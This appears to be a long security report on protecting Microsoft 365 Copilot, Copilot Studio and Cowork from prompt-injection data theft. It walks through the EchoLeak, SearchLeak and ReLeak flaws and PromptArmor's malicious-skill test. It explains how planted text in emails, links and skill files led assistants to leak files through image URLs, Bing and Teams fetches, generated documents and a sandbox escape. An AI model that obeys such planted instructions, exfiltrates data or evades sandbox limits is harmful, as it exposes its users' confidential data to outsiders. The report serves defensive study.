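Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether data policies can block the Microsoft Copilot Studio connector. *Connector classification* lists it among the connectors that they can't block. An administrator who relies on this block should test it by opening an agent in the affected environment and trying to add a trigger.

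With triggers blocked, the assistant can still read planted text. When the officer asks for the report on Friday, the assistant reads the supplier's email and the attack proceeds as before. But the attacker no longer decides when the assistant runs, and the officer is present when something odd happens. The company can no longer use agents that sort urgent mail overnight, and it still has to consider other products that run without a person, such as Copilot Cowork, which can run scheduled tasks.

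### Advanced connector policies: a list of permitted actions

Microsoft introduced advanced connector policies in November 2024 as a replacement for the three groups, partly because administrators wanted to block connectors such as SharePoint. An agent can use only the connectors on the policy's allowlist, so new connectors are blocked until an administrator adds them. Administrators can also allow only some of a connector's actions.

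For the supplier report, the administrator could allow the actions that read files and emails but not the one that sends mail. The officer would read the finished report in the chat window. If the assistant tried to follow the planted instructions and email a contract to an outside address, Power Platform would block the call.

Power Platform applies the policy both while an employee builds the agent and when the agent runs. Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)* explains that Power Platform looks up the current policy for each connector operation. This is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking every access than Conditional Access is, because Conditional Access decides only about once an hour. However, the lookup checks the action and not its details, such as who receives an email. If the officer wants the report by email, the administrator has to let the assistant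 send email, and the assistant can then write to anyone. AWS's gateway can restrict the recipient, but Microsoft documents no such setting for these policies.

The list also applies to a whole environment. If the sales department's agents in the same environment need to send email, the assistant can send email too. A shorter list for the assistant requires a separate environment. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* recommends automatically directing employees to personal environments, which makes the separation easier. It also recommends applying common rules to groups of environments, and a common list has to include whatever any agent in the group needs.

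A new policy refuses any connector that isn't on its list, but Microsoft preloads the list with the connectors that data policies can't block, including SharePoint and Outlook. An administrator who saves the list unchanged leaves open the route in the purchasing example. Removing those connectors, or single actions within them, works only in Managed Environments, which have extra administrative features.

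Microsoft announced general release of the policies on 4 June 2026. According to a line later added to the top of the notice, in the copy published by the IT company itelio, Microsoft had disabled the feature and would announce a new date. On 11 November 2026, however, Microsoft recommended the policies as a current control and mentioned no delay. Administrators can check the status above each policy, which is either "Applied" or "Not applied". Microsoft also planned to add the building-time check to its tools in stages, with Copilot Studio after Power Automate. Until the check arrives, an employee can build a forbidden agent and discover the problem only when it fails.

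### What the new list doesn't cover

Advanced connector policies cover certified connectors, which Microsoft has tested, and MCP servers. They don't yet cover custom connectors or HTTP, which are the easiest to point at an attacker's server.

They also don't cover the entries that control several of Copilot Studio's own features, including knowledge sources, channels and skills (add-ons that extend an agent). Microsoft plans separate rules for these. It scheduled one set, on how people sign in to agents, for release on 2 September 2026, according to another notice that itelio published. Advanced policies can restrict event triggers, however, because these depend on the "Microsoft Copilot Studio" connector, which the policies cover.

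As of April 2026, an administrator could block a whole MCP server but not individual tools on it. Many of Microsoft's essential connectors now support MCP. If an MCP server for mail offered one tool for reading and another for sending, allowing the server for reading would also allow sending, even if the administrator had removed the ordinary send action from the list.

Companies therefore still need the older data policies. When both systems are on, Power Platform applies the stricter rule. Microsoft also offers a mode that applies only the new policies, although the old ones remain visible in the settings. If the purchasing company switched to this mode today, it would lose its block on HTTP and its separation of Business from Non-business, and it would have to block event triggers again through the new list. *Control 1.4*, a guide for financial firms, advises them to keep both systems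 until the new one covers custom and HTTP connectors and they have moved their remaining rules across.

Even complete coverage would not restore the separation, because the new policies have no groups. Microsoft left them out because it didn't consider them effective for managing policies. If a company permits 20 connectors, 12 in Business and 8 in Non-business, the old rule blocks the 96 of 190 possible pairs that cross the groups. Under an allowlist of the same 20 connectors, one agent can combine any of the 190 pairs. If the list includes SharePoint for the purchasing department and a social network for marketing, an employee can build an agent that reads contracts and posts publicly.

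A company can restore the separation by creating one environment for purchasing and another for marketing, each with its own connector list. This is more precise than two groups for the whole organisation, but it depends on administrators keeping each list short. Microsoft has a point about the old groups, since they never separated SharePoint from Outlook in practice. But they did prevent combinations that nobody had thought about, which a list of individually acceptable connectors doesn't do.

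The Microsoft 365 admin center, rather than either of these systems, has the settings for the connectors that Microsoft 365 Copilot itself uses to reach other companies' services. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* reports that, as of 1 December 2026, these connectors can create, change and delete data as well as read it. An administrator who has carefully restricted Copilot Studio could easily miss these settings.

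### Which condition for data theft each rule removes

The table applies Willison's three conditions (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) to an assistant that reads SharePoint files and supplier emails.

| Rule | Condition it removes | What a hijacked assistant can still use |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and HTTP in different groups | Web requests, for any agent that reads SharePoint | Email, if Outlook is in the same group as SharePoint |
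| SharePoint and Outlook both in Business | None | Files, planted emails and outgoing mail |
| Public websites blocked as a knowledge source | Untrusted content from those websites | Planted text in emails, files and forms |
| Sign-in required | Untrusted content typed in the chat by strangers, and the agent's answers to them | Planted text in emails, and outgoing mail |
| Event triggers blocked | None | The same access as before, once a person starts the agent |
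| Sending left off the list of Outlook actions | Outgoing email | Any other permitted action that reaches outsiders |

Conditional Access does not cover agents that answer anyone who has the link. The sign-in rule closes this gap. Once an administrator blocks Microsoft's "Chat without Microsoft Entra ID authentication" entry, employees can publish only agents that require a sign-in.

None of these rules removes private data or untrusted content entirely, because the report needs the price lists and the emails. The last row is therefore the most useful protection for the purchasing officer. The list has to leave out every other action that could reach an outsider, including any offered by an MCP server. Even then, the assistant can give the officer a false report.

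### Do strict lists push staff towards unapproved tools?

An officer who can't publish the assistant still has to write a report, and might upload the 12 files to a chatbot on a personal account, where the company has no connector policy, label rule or log. If enough employees did this, a strict connector list could expose more data than it protects.

Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved AI agents for work, and that 32% of the data-security incidents at organisations it surveyed involved generative AI tools. The first figure doesn't compare companies with strict and lenient lists, so it can't show that strict lists drove employees to unapproved agents. Some may have preferred another product or worked for a company that offered none. The second figure covers generative AI tools of any kind, including approved ones.

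The drawbacks of a strict list also depend on what it blocks. Blocking the sending action is only a small inconvenience, because the officer can still read the report in the chat. Blocking Outlook altogether makes the assistant useless and gives the officer a much stronger reason to look elsewhere. A list that fits the task is therefore less likely to cause the problem than a short list of connectors chosen without looking at the work.

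Before restricting connectors, administrators can check which connectors and operations each agent uses in an inventory that Microsoft has offered in preview since June 2026. Microsoft recommends starting with a restrictive policy for most environments and adding targeted exceptions once someone has approved them. Pentyala's *Step by Step* describes Power Shield, a procedure in Copilot Studio's add-on kit for requesting and approving access to a connector.

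Exceptions take time, and Microsoft concedes that requiring separate approval for every early idea can slow adoption. If approval takes three weeks, an employee with a report due on Friday will probably use whatever tool works. That is a good reason to approve harmless requests quickly, but a weaker reason to leave every connector open. Employees who could build anything in Copilot Studio might still use outside tools, and their approved agents would be easier to exploit.

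## Data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

A connector policy can stop an employee's agent from calling outside web addresses, but Microsoft 365 Copilot can reach them without a connector. When it answers a question, the user's browser loads any images in the answer, and Microsoft's servers process files and links in the background. Between January 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported three sets of flaws that let attackers use these ordinary functions to steal data. Microsoft has fixed all of them, and no actual theft is publicly known.

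### EchoLeak: an email and no click

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Copilot works, according to Fortune (2025). It reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and Aim published its findings on 11 June. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

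The planted text arrived in an email, which anyone outside the company could send. Microsoft's filter checks whatever Copilot reads for planted instructions. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the filter missed this email because its text read like guidance for the employee who received it. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. Aim calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim only has to use Copilot normally.

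Copilot could search everything the employee could open, including the mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The attacker could steal whatever was in the model's input when it processed the email: the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name. If the purchasing officer had asked for the weekly supplier report, the input would have included rival suppliers' prices.

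The data left in the web address of an image, which the browser fetched automatically. To prevent this, Microsoft's software removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, and the page limited where the browser could load images from. But the removal step missed some ways of writing a link. The permitted sources also included a Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request, so the browser could send the data to Teams, which passed it to the attacker.

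Copilot's answer also didn't list the malicious email as a source, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and confirmed that no customers had been affected. Aim's researchers know of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes the flaw as the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft. Willison (2025) sees it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. Those attacks typically required the user to click a link, and EchoLeak's advance was to remove that step.

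### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim's researchers call the underlying fault an LLM (large language model) scope violation. Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak the untrusted source was an outsider's email, and the trusted data was everything else Copilot had retrieved.

In an access token, a scope is a permission, and EchoLeak stayed within Copilot's permissions. Ravia instead applies "scope" to the email, meaning that text from outside the company should have no power over data from inside it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, much as the customer used Hardy's compiler.

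Ravia defends the new term with an analogy. Programmers already used "buffer overflow" for a broad family of memory errors, but naming one type, the stack overflow, helped them build a defence specific to it. Similarly, a guard could check whether outside text is directing the model towards internal data, regardless of whether the email looks malicious. Aim built such a guard, so it had a commercial interest in the idea.

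The hard part of the definition is "explicit consent". Suppose a supplier writes, "Please check these prices against our current contract." This is outside text that directs the model to internal data, but the officer may well want the assistant to do it. A guard can't distinguish this request from an attack without information about what the officer agreed to, and a request for "the weekly report" doesn't provide that information.

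### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

A year later, Varonis, a data-security company, found a route that needed no email in the victim's mailbox. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft page where employees use Copilot to search company data. The link contained the attacker's instructions in place of a search request, and Copilot followed them. An attacker could send the link through any channel, including WhatsApp, and tools that look for suspicious addresses would find only microsoft.com. According to The Next Web, Taler had already used the technique against the consumer version of Copilot, in a flaw called Reprompt that Microsoft patched in January 2026. Taler was surprised that it also worked on the business version, which has extra safeguards.

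After the click, Copilot could search the employee's mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. The published demonstration stole only the title of an email, which sometimes contains a sign-in code. Taler also lists salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk, which follows from what Copilot can search.

The attack again sent the stolen title out in an image address. Microsoft converted any active content in an answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the conversion. The browser's list of permitted sites included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which can fetch images from other addresses. Bing's servers therefore passed the title to the attacker.

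Microsoft reports in its advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) that it has fully mitigated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824), that customers don't need to do anything, and that it knows of no exploitation. It rates the flaw "Critical" but scores it 6.5 out of 10. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, the US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5 on the basis that the attack needs no user action. Varonis's own account supports Microsoft on that point, since the victim has to click.

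### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 it published three more flaws. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. This time the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

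The planted text arrived by email, as in EchoLeak, and took effect when the employee asked Copilot for help that involved reading the mail. Microsoft's filter missed it again. Copilot itself refused a direct instruction but obeyed one that looked like a normal part of the job, TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports. Copilot then had the victim's access to emails, documents and financial information, and asked for no approval before the data left. The team found a separate way out for each flaw:

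- Bing. Copilot put confidential text in an image address, and Bing's servers requested that address.
- Generated files. Copilot wrote a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained a link with the stolen text. When the file reached OneDrive or SharePoint, a Microsoft background service followed the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended.
- The code sandbox. Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no outside connection. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the block relied on settings that code in the sandbox could change.

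The researchers did not show all three flaws working together. They reported them between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. An assistant that prepared the supplier report every Friday would have run 16 times with at least one reported flaw still unfixed.

| Case | How the planted text arrived | What the victim did | How the data left | Known real use |
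|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, fixed May 2025 | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image request through Teams | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak, fixed by June 2026 | Link to a Microsoft page | Clicked once | Image request through Bing | None, according to Microsoft |
| ReLeak, Bing route (CVE-2026-124115) | Email | Asked Copilot for help | Image request through Bing | None known to Cato |
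| ReLeak, file route (CVE-2026-124132) | Email | Asked Copilot for help | Background service that processes files | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, sandbox route (CVE-2026-78501) | Email | Asked Copilot for help | Program in Copilot's sandbox | None known to Cato |

Microsoft's statements about whether attackers used these methods on real victims are stronger evidence than Cato's, because the requests passed through Microsoft's servers and Cato can't see the server records. A victim would probably have noticed little in any of the five attacks.

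### Every permission worked as intended

In all five attacks, Copilot opened only material that its user could open, and the attacker never signed in or obtained a password. Taler describes the attacker as inheriting the victim's access, so Copilot was a confused deputy each time.

The defences that failed were all of another kind, controlling what could influence Copilot and where its output could go. They were a filter for malicious text, a step that cleaned up answers, a list of image sources, and a sandbox. The containment argument holds only if every route to the outside world passes through a limit, and each route in the table bypassed one.

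The data also left through services that companies trust. At the company's firewall, the EchoLeak and SearchLeak traffic would have looked like an employee's browser loading an image from Teams or Bing. In ReLeak's file and sandbox routes, the last step began on Microsoft's servers, so the company's own network equipment would presumably not have detected it.

### Which controls would have helped

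The researchers' findings mostly concern Microsoft's built-in defences. What a customer's rules would have done is therefore an inference from how each rule works.

| Control | EchoLeak and ReLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Access | No effect | No effect on the theft, but could stop a sign-in with a stolen code |
| Label with a DLP rule | Keeps the content of labelled items from the attacker | The same, though a title might still leak |
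| Exclusion of external email | Keeps the planted email from Copilot | Doesn't stop the link, but hides mail from outside senders |
| Outgoing requests blocked on every route | Stops the theft | Stops the theft |

Conditional Access would have approved every request, because the user and the service were both genuine. After SearchLeak, however, a policy that requires a company device would block an attacker who tried to sign in as the officer with a stolen code.

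Labels with a DLP rule would have reduced the loss, because EchoLeak could take only what was in the model's input, and the rule keeps labelled content out of that input. A sign-in code sent by an outside website would still have been exposed, since nobody labels such messages. An attack during the Copilot bug of early 2026 could also have reached confidential drafts and sent mail.

Ravia's statement that no setting could have prevented EchoLeak is compatible with this, because a label rule wouldn't have prevented the attack but would have determined what the attacker got. Removing old permissions has the same effect without depending on labels. For this reason, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's cyber-response agency, ThaiCERT, advises companies to reassess data access.

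Excluding external email would probably have been the most effective rule against EchoLeak and ReLeak, because Copilot would not have read the attacker's message unless a colleague forwarded it. The rule's preview came too late for EchoLeak but in time for ReLeak. The rule would not have blocked SearchLeak's link, but it might have made the theft less useful, because Copilot would not have read sign-in codes emailed by outside services.

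The connector policies in Copilot Studio had no bearing on any of these attacks, because every way out was a function of Copilot itself.

### Why the list of image sources wasn't enough

Blocking outgoing requests is the only control in the table that would have stopped the theft in every case, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. A web page can include a content security policy, a set of rules that the browser enforces on everything the page loads. One of these rules lists the allowed image sources, and if a manipulated answer contains an image from any other source, the browser doesn't request it. The model doesn't influence this decision, so the wording of a planted email can't change it.

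Copilot's page already had such a list when Aim studied it. The list Ravia published has 29 different entries, and 11 of them cover every address under a domain. SharePoint was one of those 11, although anyone, including an attacker, can rent a SharePoint site. Bing was also on the list, a year before Varonis used it.

The list checks only where the browser's request goes first. If Bing will fetch any address it receives, permission to contact Bing amounts to permission to contact the whole web. Bing acts as a second confused deputy because it contacts the attacker's server for the browser, which is not allowed to do so directly. Taler therefore advises developers to treat every permitted service that fetches addresses for its users as a possible route for stolen data. Taler also recommends sanitizing an answer before the browser displays any of it.

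ReLeak's other two routes did not involve the browser's list. The service that processed generated files ran on Microsoft's servers, where rules that a web page gives to a browser do not apply. The sandbox had its own restriction, which failed separately. To block every route, Microsoft would have needed to limit each component that can make a request on Copilot's behalf, including any added with new features.

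Microsoft has been fixing these flaws one at a time. It fixed SearchLeak by 4 June 2026, and from late July Cato was reporting flaws that included another route through Bing. The June fix apparently blocked the attack chain Varonis found but left attackers other ways to use Bing. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the dates support its conclusion.

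Customers can do little to stop these attacks themselves. A company could block Bing or Teams on its own network, but its staff use those services all day, and ReLeak's file and sandbox routes would stay open. Varonis and ThaiCERT suggest watching for unusual Copilot search links, and ThaiCERT also suggests watching for abnormal traffic to Bing's image service. Such monitoring might reveal an attack like SearchLeak after the data had gone.

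### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that blocks at once many of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intends it for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

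Lockdown Mode turns off images in answers, the Deep Research feature, Agent Mode, file downloads, live connectors and network access for Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code. Web browsing still works, but only on copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. If planted text tells ChatGPT to open an address that contains stolen data, the request goes to OpenAI's store and never reaches the attacker's server. OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning they hold whatever the model does. When OpenAI can't strongly guarantee that for a feature, it disables the feature.

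Lockdown Mode doesn't make the model harder to manipulate. OpenAI warns in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that instructions planted in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. The setting also doesn't guarantee that data won't leak. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI names three remaining risks: apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. ReLeak's file route is a good example of an unforeseen combination, since writing a document and checking a saved file both look harmless.

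In company accounts, administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that OpenAI advises them to review how each action could leak data before enabling it. If they enabled only reading actions, ChatGPT could write the purchasing officer's report in the chat window, but it couldn't look up a delivery on the haulier's live website or email the result.

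That is a much larger sacrifice than a list of image sources, which users barely notice. It suits a lawyer working on an acquisition better than a purchasing department that wants its reports to arrive unattended. Microsoft faces the same trade-off with Copilot. It has been adding ways for the assistant to act, and an attacker can test each one as a way to steal data.

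## Copilot Cowork: an agent that sends messages and runs on a schedule

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out office tasks as well as answering questions. Copilot Chat can draft an email, and Cowork can also send it. The employee describes a job in ordinary language, and Cowork breaks it into steps and works through them for minutes or hours. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview*, it can send mail, post in Teams, schedule meetings, create documents and search the company's files. *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (Moore, 2026) reported its general release on 16 June.

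Cowork uses delegated access, so it can again reach 40,000 files when working for the purchasing officer. It also asks the user to approve sensitive actions. Microsoft's *Application card* calls this Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and states that no irreversible action happens without a person's consent. The user decides at the moment of the action, with the content on screen, whereas Conditional Access, data-loss rules and connector policies apply decisions an administrator made in advance.

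### When Cowork asks for approval

Before Cowork emails a colleague, it shows the draft and a Send button. The user can approve the message, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions for the rest of the conversation. If several requests are waiting, the user can accept them together with "Approve All".

When Cowork connects to another company's service, a user can set a tool, such as one that edits records in the project tracker Jira, to "Always allow" (Heil, 2026, *Copilot Cowork Governance*). The setting persists across conversations, but Cowork asks for approval again if the publisher changes the tool.

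In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported that Cowork sends messages to the user's own account without asking for approval, and that users have no setting to change this. Microsoft's user guide does not mention this exception.

| What Cowork is about to do | Does it ask first? |
|---|---|
| Email a supplier for the first time in a conversation | Yes, with a preview |
| Send a similar email after the user chose "Don't ask again" | Not until a new conversation |
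| Change a record with a connector tool set to "Always allow" | No |
| Email a supplier during a scheduled task | Yes, unless the user approved this during setup |
| Email the user, or message them in Teams | No, according to PromptArmor |

### PromptArmor's test

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how an attacker could use this exception. The planted text was in a skill, a file that tells Cowork how to do a particular kind of task. Users keep skills in a OneDrive folder, which Cowork checks at the start of every conversation. Users can write their own skills or upload ones they find online, and Microsoft doesn't validate them. PromptArmor's skill had 81 lines, five of which were malicious.

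1. The user uploads the skill and later asks Cowork to review the week's work.
2. Cowork loads the skill and follows the planted lines. It collects download links for the user's files.
3. Cowork puts the links in a Teams message to the user, which needs no approval.
4. The user opens the message. Teams loads an outside image, as the browser did in EchoLeak, and the request carries the links to the attacker.
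5. The attacker opens the links and downloads the files.

The chain completed in all five trials, but a true success rate of 55% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Even 55% is far above the 0.5% to 8.5% in the public competition. But attackers in that competition had to plant instructions in material the model was only supposed to read, whereas Cowork is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file. PromptArmor argues that the source of the instructions doesn't matter and names web pages and MCP servers as alternatives. It doesn't report success rates for those, so we can't infer much from the five trials about how often a planted email would work.

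A more capable model made the theft worse. PromptArmor first ran the attack with Cowork choosing between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, then repeated it with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus searched more thoroughly and also leaked every document from the user's other Cowork sessions that week.

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, described the problem as a design risk, not a bug. On 26 May, Willison (2026) called preventing data theft the biggest continuing challenge in designing agents. Neither PromptArmor's report nor Microsoft's user guide mentions a fix for the exception. Microsoft did fix a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox by 19 August, eight weeks after PromptArmor reported it, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*.

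### Why a message to oneself can be dangerous

Microsoft doesn't explain the exception, but convenience may be one reason. One of Microsoft's example requests is "Send me a daily briefing every morning at 9 AM", and a briefing that waits for approval is much less convenient. A message from Cowork to its own user also appears to disclose nothing, since the user can already open everything Cowork can.

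That reasoning is based only on who receives the message. The harm in PromptArmor's test came from the content, because displaying it made Teams contact another server. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, lists "actions involving other people" among those that need approval. A message to oneself has no other recipient, but this one involved the attacker as soon as the user opened it.

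The same weakness affects the rule in the purchasing example that lets the assistant send only to the officer, a limit that looked strong. Adding a rule about content would close the gap. For example, one rule could require approval for messages to anyone but the officer, and another could refuse any message that contains outside images or links.

| Message from the assistant | Recipient rule | Content rule |
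|---|---|---|
| The report in plain text, to the officer | Allows it | Allows it |
| The report with an outside image that carries download links, to the officer | Allows it | Refuses it |
| A rival's prices in plain text, to an outside address | Asks | Allows it |
| A false report in plain text, to the officer | Allows it | Allows it |

Each rule catches a theft that the other misses, so the company needs both. The content rule would also remove the haulier's tracking links from a genuine report, though an allowlist of web addresses could prevent this. Neither rule detects the false report, because its recipient and form are both permitted.

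### Download links that need no sign-in

The links that Cowork collected are pre-authenticated, so anyone who opens one can download the file. They resemble the capabilities that Hardy proposed in this respect, but in the systems Hardy had in mind, the operating system guards capabilities and a program can't write one out as text. A model can copy a link into a message because a link is text.

The attacker's download therefore needs no token from Entra ID, and Conditional Access has no request to evaluate. EchoLeak could take only what was in the model's input, but a short link can give an attacker a whole spreadsheet that Cowork never opened.

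Heil reports that Purview's data-loss rule for labelled files covers Cowork. The rule keeps a file's content away from the model, but it may not stop Cowork from obtaining a download link for the file. PromptArmor didn't test this, so administrators who rely on labels should check.

A label that encrypts the file is safer, because the attacker has no right to open the downloaded copy. However, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork can't read encrypted files, even when the user can.

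### Scheduled runs

Users can have Cowork repeat a task at set times, with up to 25 scheduled prompts according to Heil, or start one when an email or Teams message arrives. Administrators can block event triggers in Copilot Studio, but that control applies to the agents that staff build there. Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork* explains that an event-driven task prepares a message and then waits for approval. For a scheduled task, however, users can give the required approvals during setup so that it can run unattended.

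Approving a scheduled message in advance is a weaker control than approving each message before it is sent. When the purchasing officer approves "email the report to the warehouse manager every Friday", the officer can check the recipient but not the text of future reports. If a planted instruction changes the report in week six, nobody sees a preview. Microsoft lets the user run a new task immediately and watch, but this tests the task only on that day's data.

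A message to the officer's own account needs no approval, even during setup. PromptArmor's test asked for a weekly review, which it notes is the kind of task people would schedule. Because the skill stays in the user's folder, one upload could lead to 52 thefts a year, each covering that week's documents. Someone watching Cowork might pause the task, but PromptArmor found that Cowork's activity log never displayed the content of the malicious message.

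Repetition also makes unreliable attacks more dangerous. Suppose a planted instruction in a skill works only 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the competition. A task that loads the skill on 250 working days would have about a 71% chance of at least one successful attack, if the runs were independent.

### Narrower permissions and the download block

PromptArmor mainly recommends reducing what employees can open. Its guide for administrators, *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), describes how to restrict a SharePoint site to one security group and keep sites out of Copilot's search. These measures would protect the restructuring plan from a hijacked Cowork session, but they would have done less in PromptArmor's test. The attack looked for recently edited documents, which are mostly files that people need for their work, so the officer would still have lost the 12 supplier files.

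SharePoint administrators can also block downloads for a site or a sensitivity label, which stops Cowork from getting download links for the protected files. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by PromptArmor, people can then open the files only in a browser, not in apps such as Word and Excel, and can't download, print or sync them.

That drawback might be acceptable for board papers, but it would be a daily nuisance for a purchasing officer who compares price lists in Excel. The block also doesn't stop Cowork from reading the files, so a hijacked session could still leak prices by copying them into a message. The block would reduce the exposure, though, because an attacker would get passages instead of complete spreadsheets.

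The company can also decide who has Cowork. Heil found in November that a spending policy now controls access, and that Cowork's entry in the list of agents, which PromptArmor's May 2026 guide tells administrators to use, no longer does. A spending policy that gives the whole company a single credit gives everyone access, even if another policy was meant to restrict Cowork to a pilot group.

### How much human approval is worth

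A person can judge things that the other controls can't. The officer knows that a supplier has no reason to receive a rival's contract, even though the token, the connector and the recipient's address are all valid. Approval also doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the instructions, as long as the approval prompt shows the officer what the agent is about to do.

The value of the approval step depends on how often the officer refuses a bad request. The earlier estimate gave 200 malicious emails a 63% chance of at least one success. If every theft needed approval, that chance would fall to about 10% if the officer caught nine out of ten, and to 39% if the officer caught half. It would stay at 63% if the officer approved everything.

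People get little practice at refusing Cowork's requests. An officer who sends 40 messages a week through Cowork approves about 2,000 a year, and perhaps one of them is malicious. The risk is approval fatigue, in which people confirm routine requests without reading them. Invariant Labs and Meta both pointed to it in 2025, and Microsoft warns users about over-reliance in its application card because mistakes in AI output are hard to detect. None of the three reports how often this happens. The card describes tests of whether an attacker can make Cowork act without proper approval, but no test of whether users notice a harmful request when Cowork shows them one.

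PromptArmor advises companies to prohibit "Don't ask again" for sending, posting, scheduling and changing files. Heil found no documented setting that lets an administrator force approval or disable "Always allow", so such a ban depends on staff following it. It would also tire users by showing them more prompts. Leaving routine cases to fixed rules would better protect their attention. If software removed outside images from every message Cowork sends, PromptArmor's attack would fail without anyone reading a prompt.

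Approval works best when the danger is easy to see, as with an unfamiliar address in the recipient line. It might not have stopped PromptArmor's attack even if Cowork had required it for messages to oneself. The officer would have seen a recap of the week, with the harmful part in an image's URL. Cowork has a "Show parameters" option for technical details, but few purchasing officers would open it for a message to themselves.

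Microsoft's newest agent, Autopilot, will make approval harder still. Microsoft announced it on 17 November 2026 and first offered it to some American customers. It runs continuously and pursues a goal for days or weeks. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026) reports that one of Microsoft's example jobs is evaluating suppliers, including preparing meetings and chasing colleagues for updates. Each Autopilot has its own Entra agent identity, so administrators can restrict it or cut off its access, and logs record its actions separately from its user's. Users can require it to ask before important actions, but the more often they do, the more they will have to supervise an agent meant to work without them.

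## Policies written for a single task: how much a hijacked agent can still do

Fixed rules avoid the fatigue that affects a person approving messages, but the rules in the earlier sections stay the same whatever the user asks for. That works much better for the weekly supplier report than for a general assistant. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool called send_money. If the user asks the assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the assistant needs to call send_money. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the same call is theft. A permanent rule has to either allow the tool, which lets a hijacked assistant send money while summarizing the inbox, or forbid it, which prevents the refund.

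The alternative is to write a new policy for each request. A model drafts it from the request before the agent has read anything an outsider could have planted, and ordinary software then checks the agent's calls against it. How much a hijacked agent can still do depends on how precisely the policy describes the task.

### Models don't limit themselves

Two experiments from 2026 give little support to the idea that a good model will use only the access each task needs.

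In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten working MCP servers, with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools each on average, and 50 malicious instructions worded to look like part of the job. They paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious instructions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3 each faced 500 attacks in each of two working modes.

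The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. The rate was 90.55% against agents that chose each step as they went and 79.05% against agents that wrote a complete plan first. The models were somewhat more likely to refuse to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure than to refuse to tamper with a task list. No other defence was in place, so the figures mainly show how little protection the models' own resistance provides when the tools are powerful and the attack is well written. Newer models may resist better.

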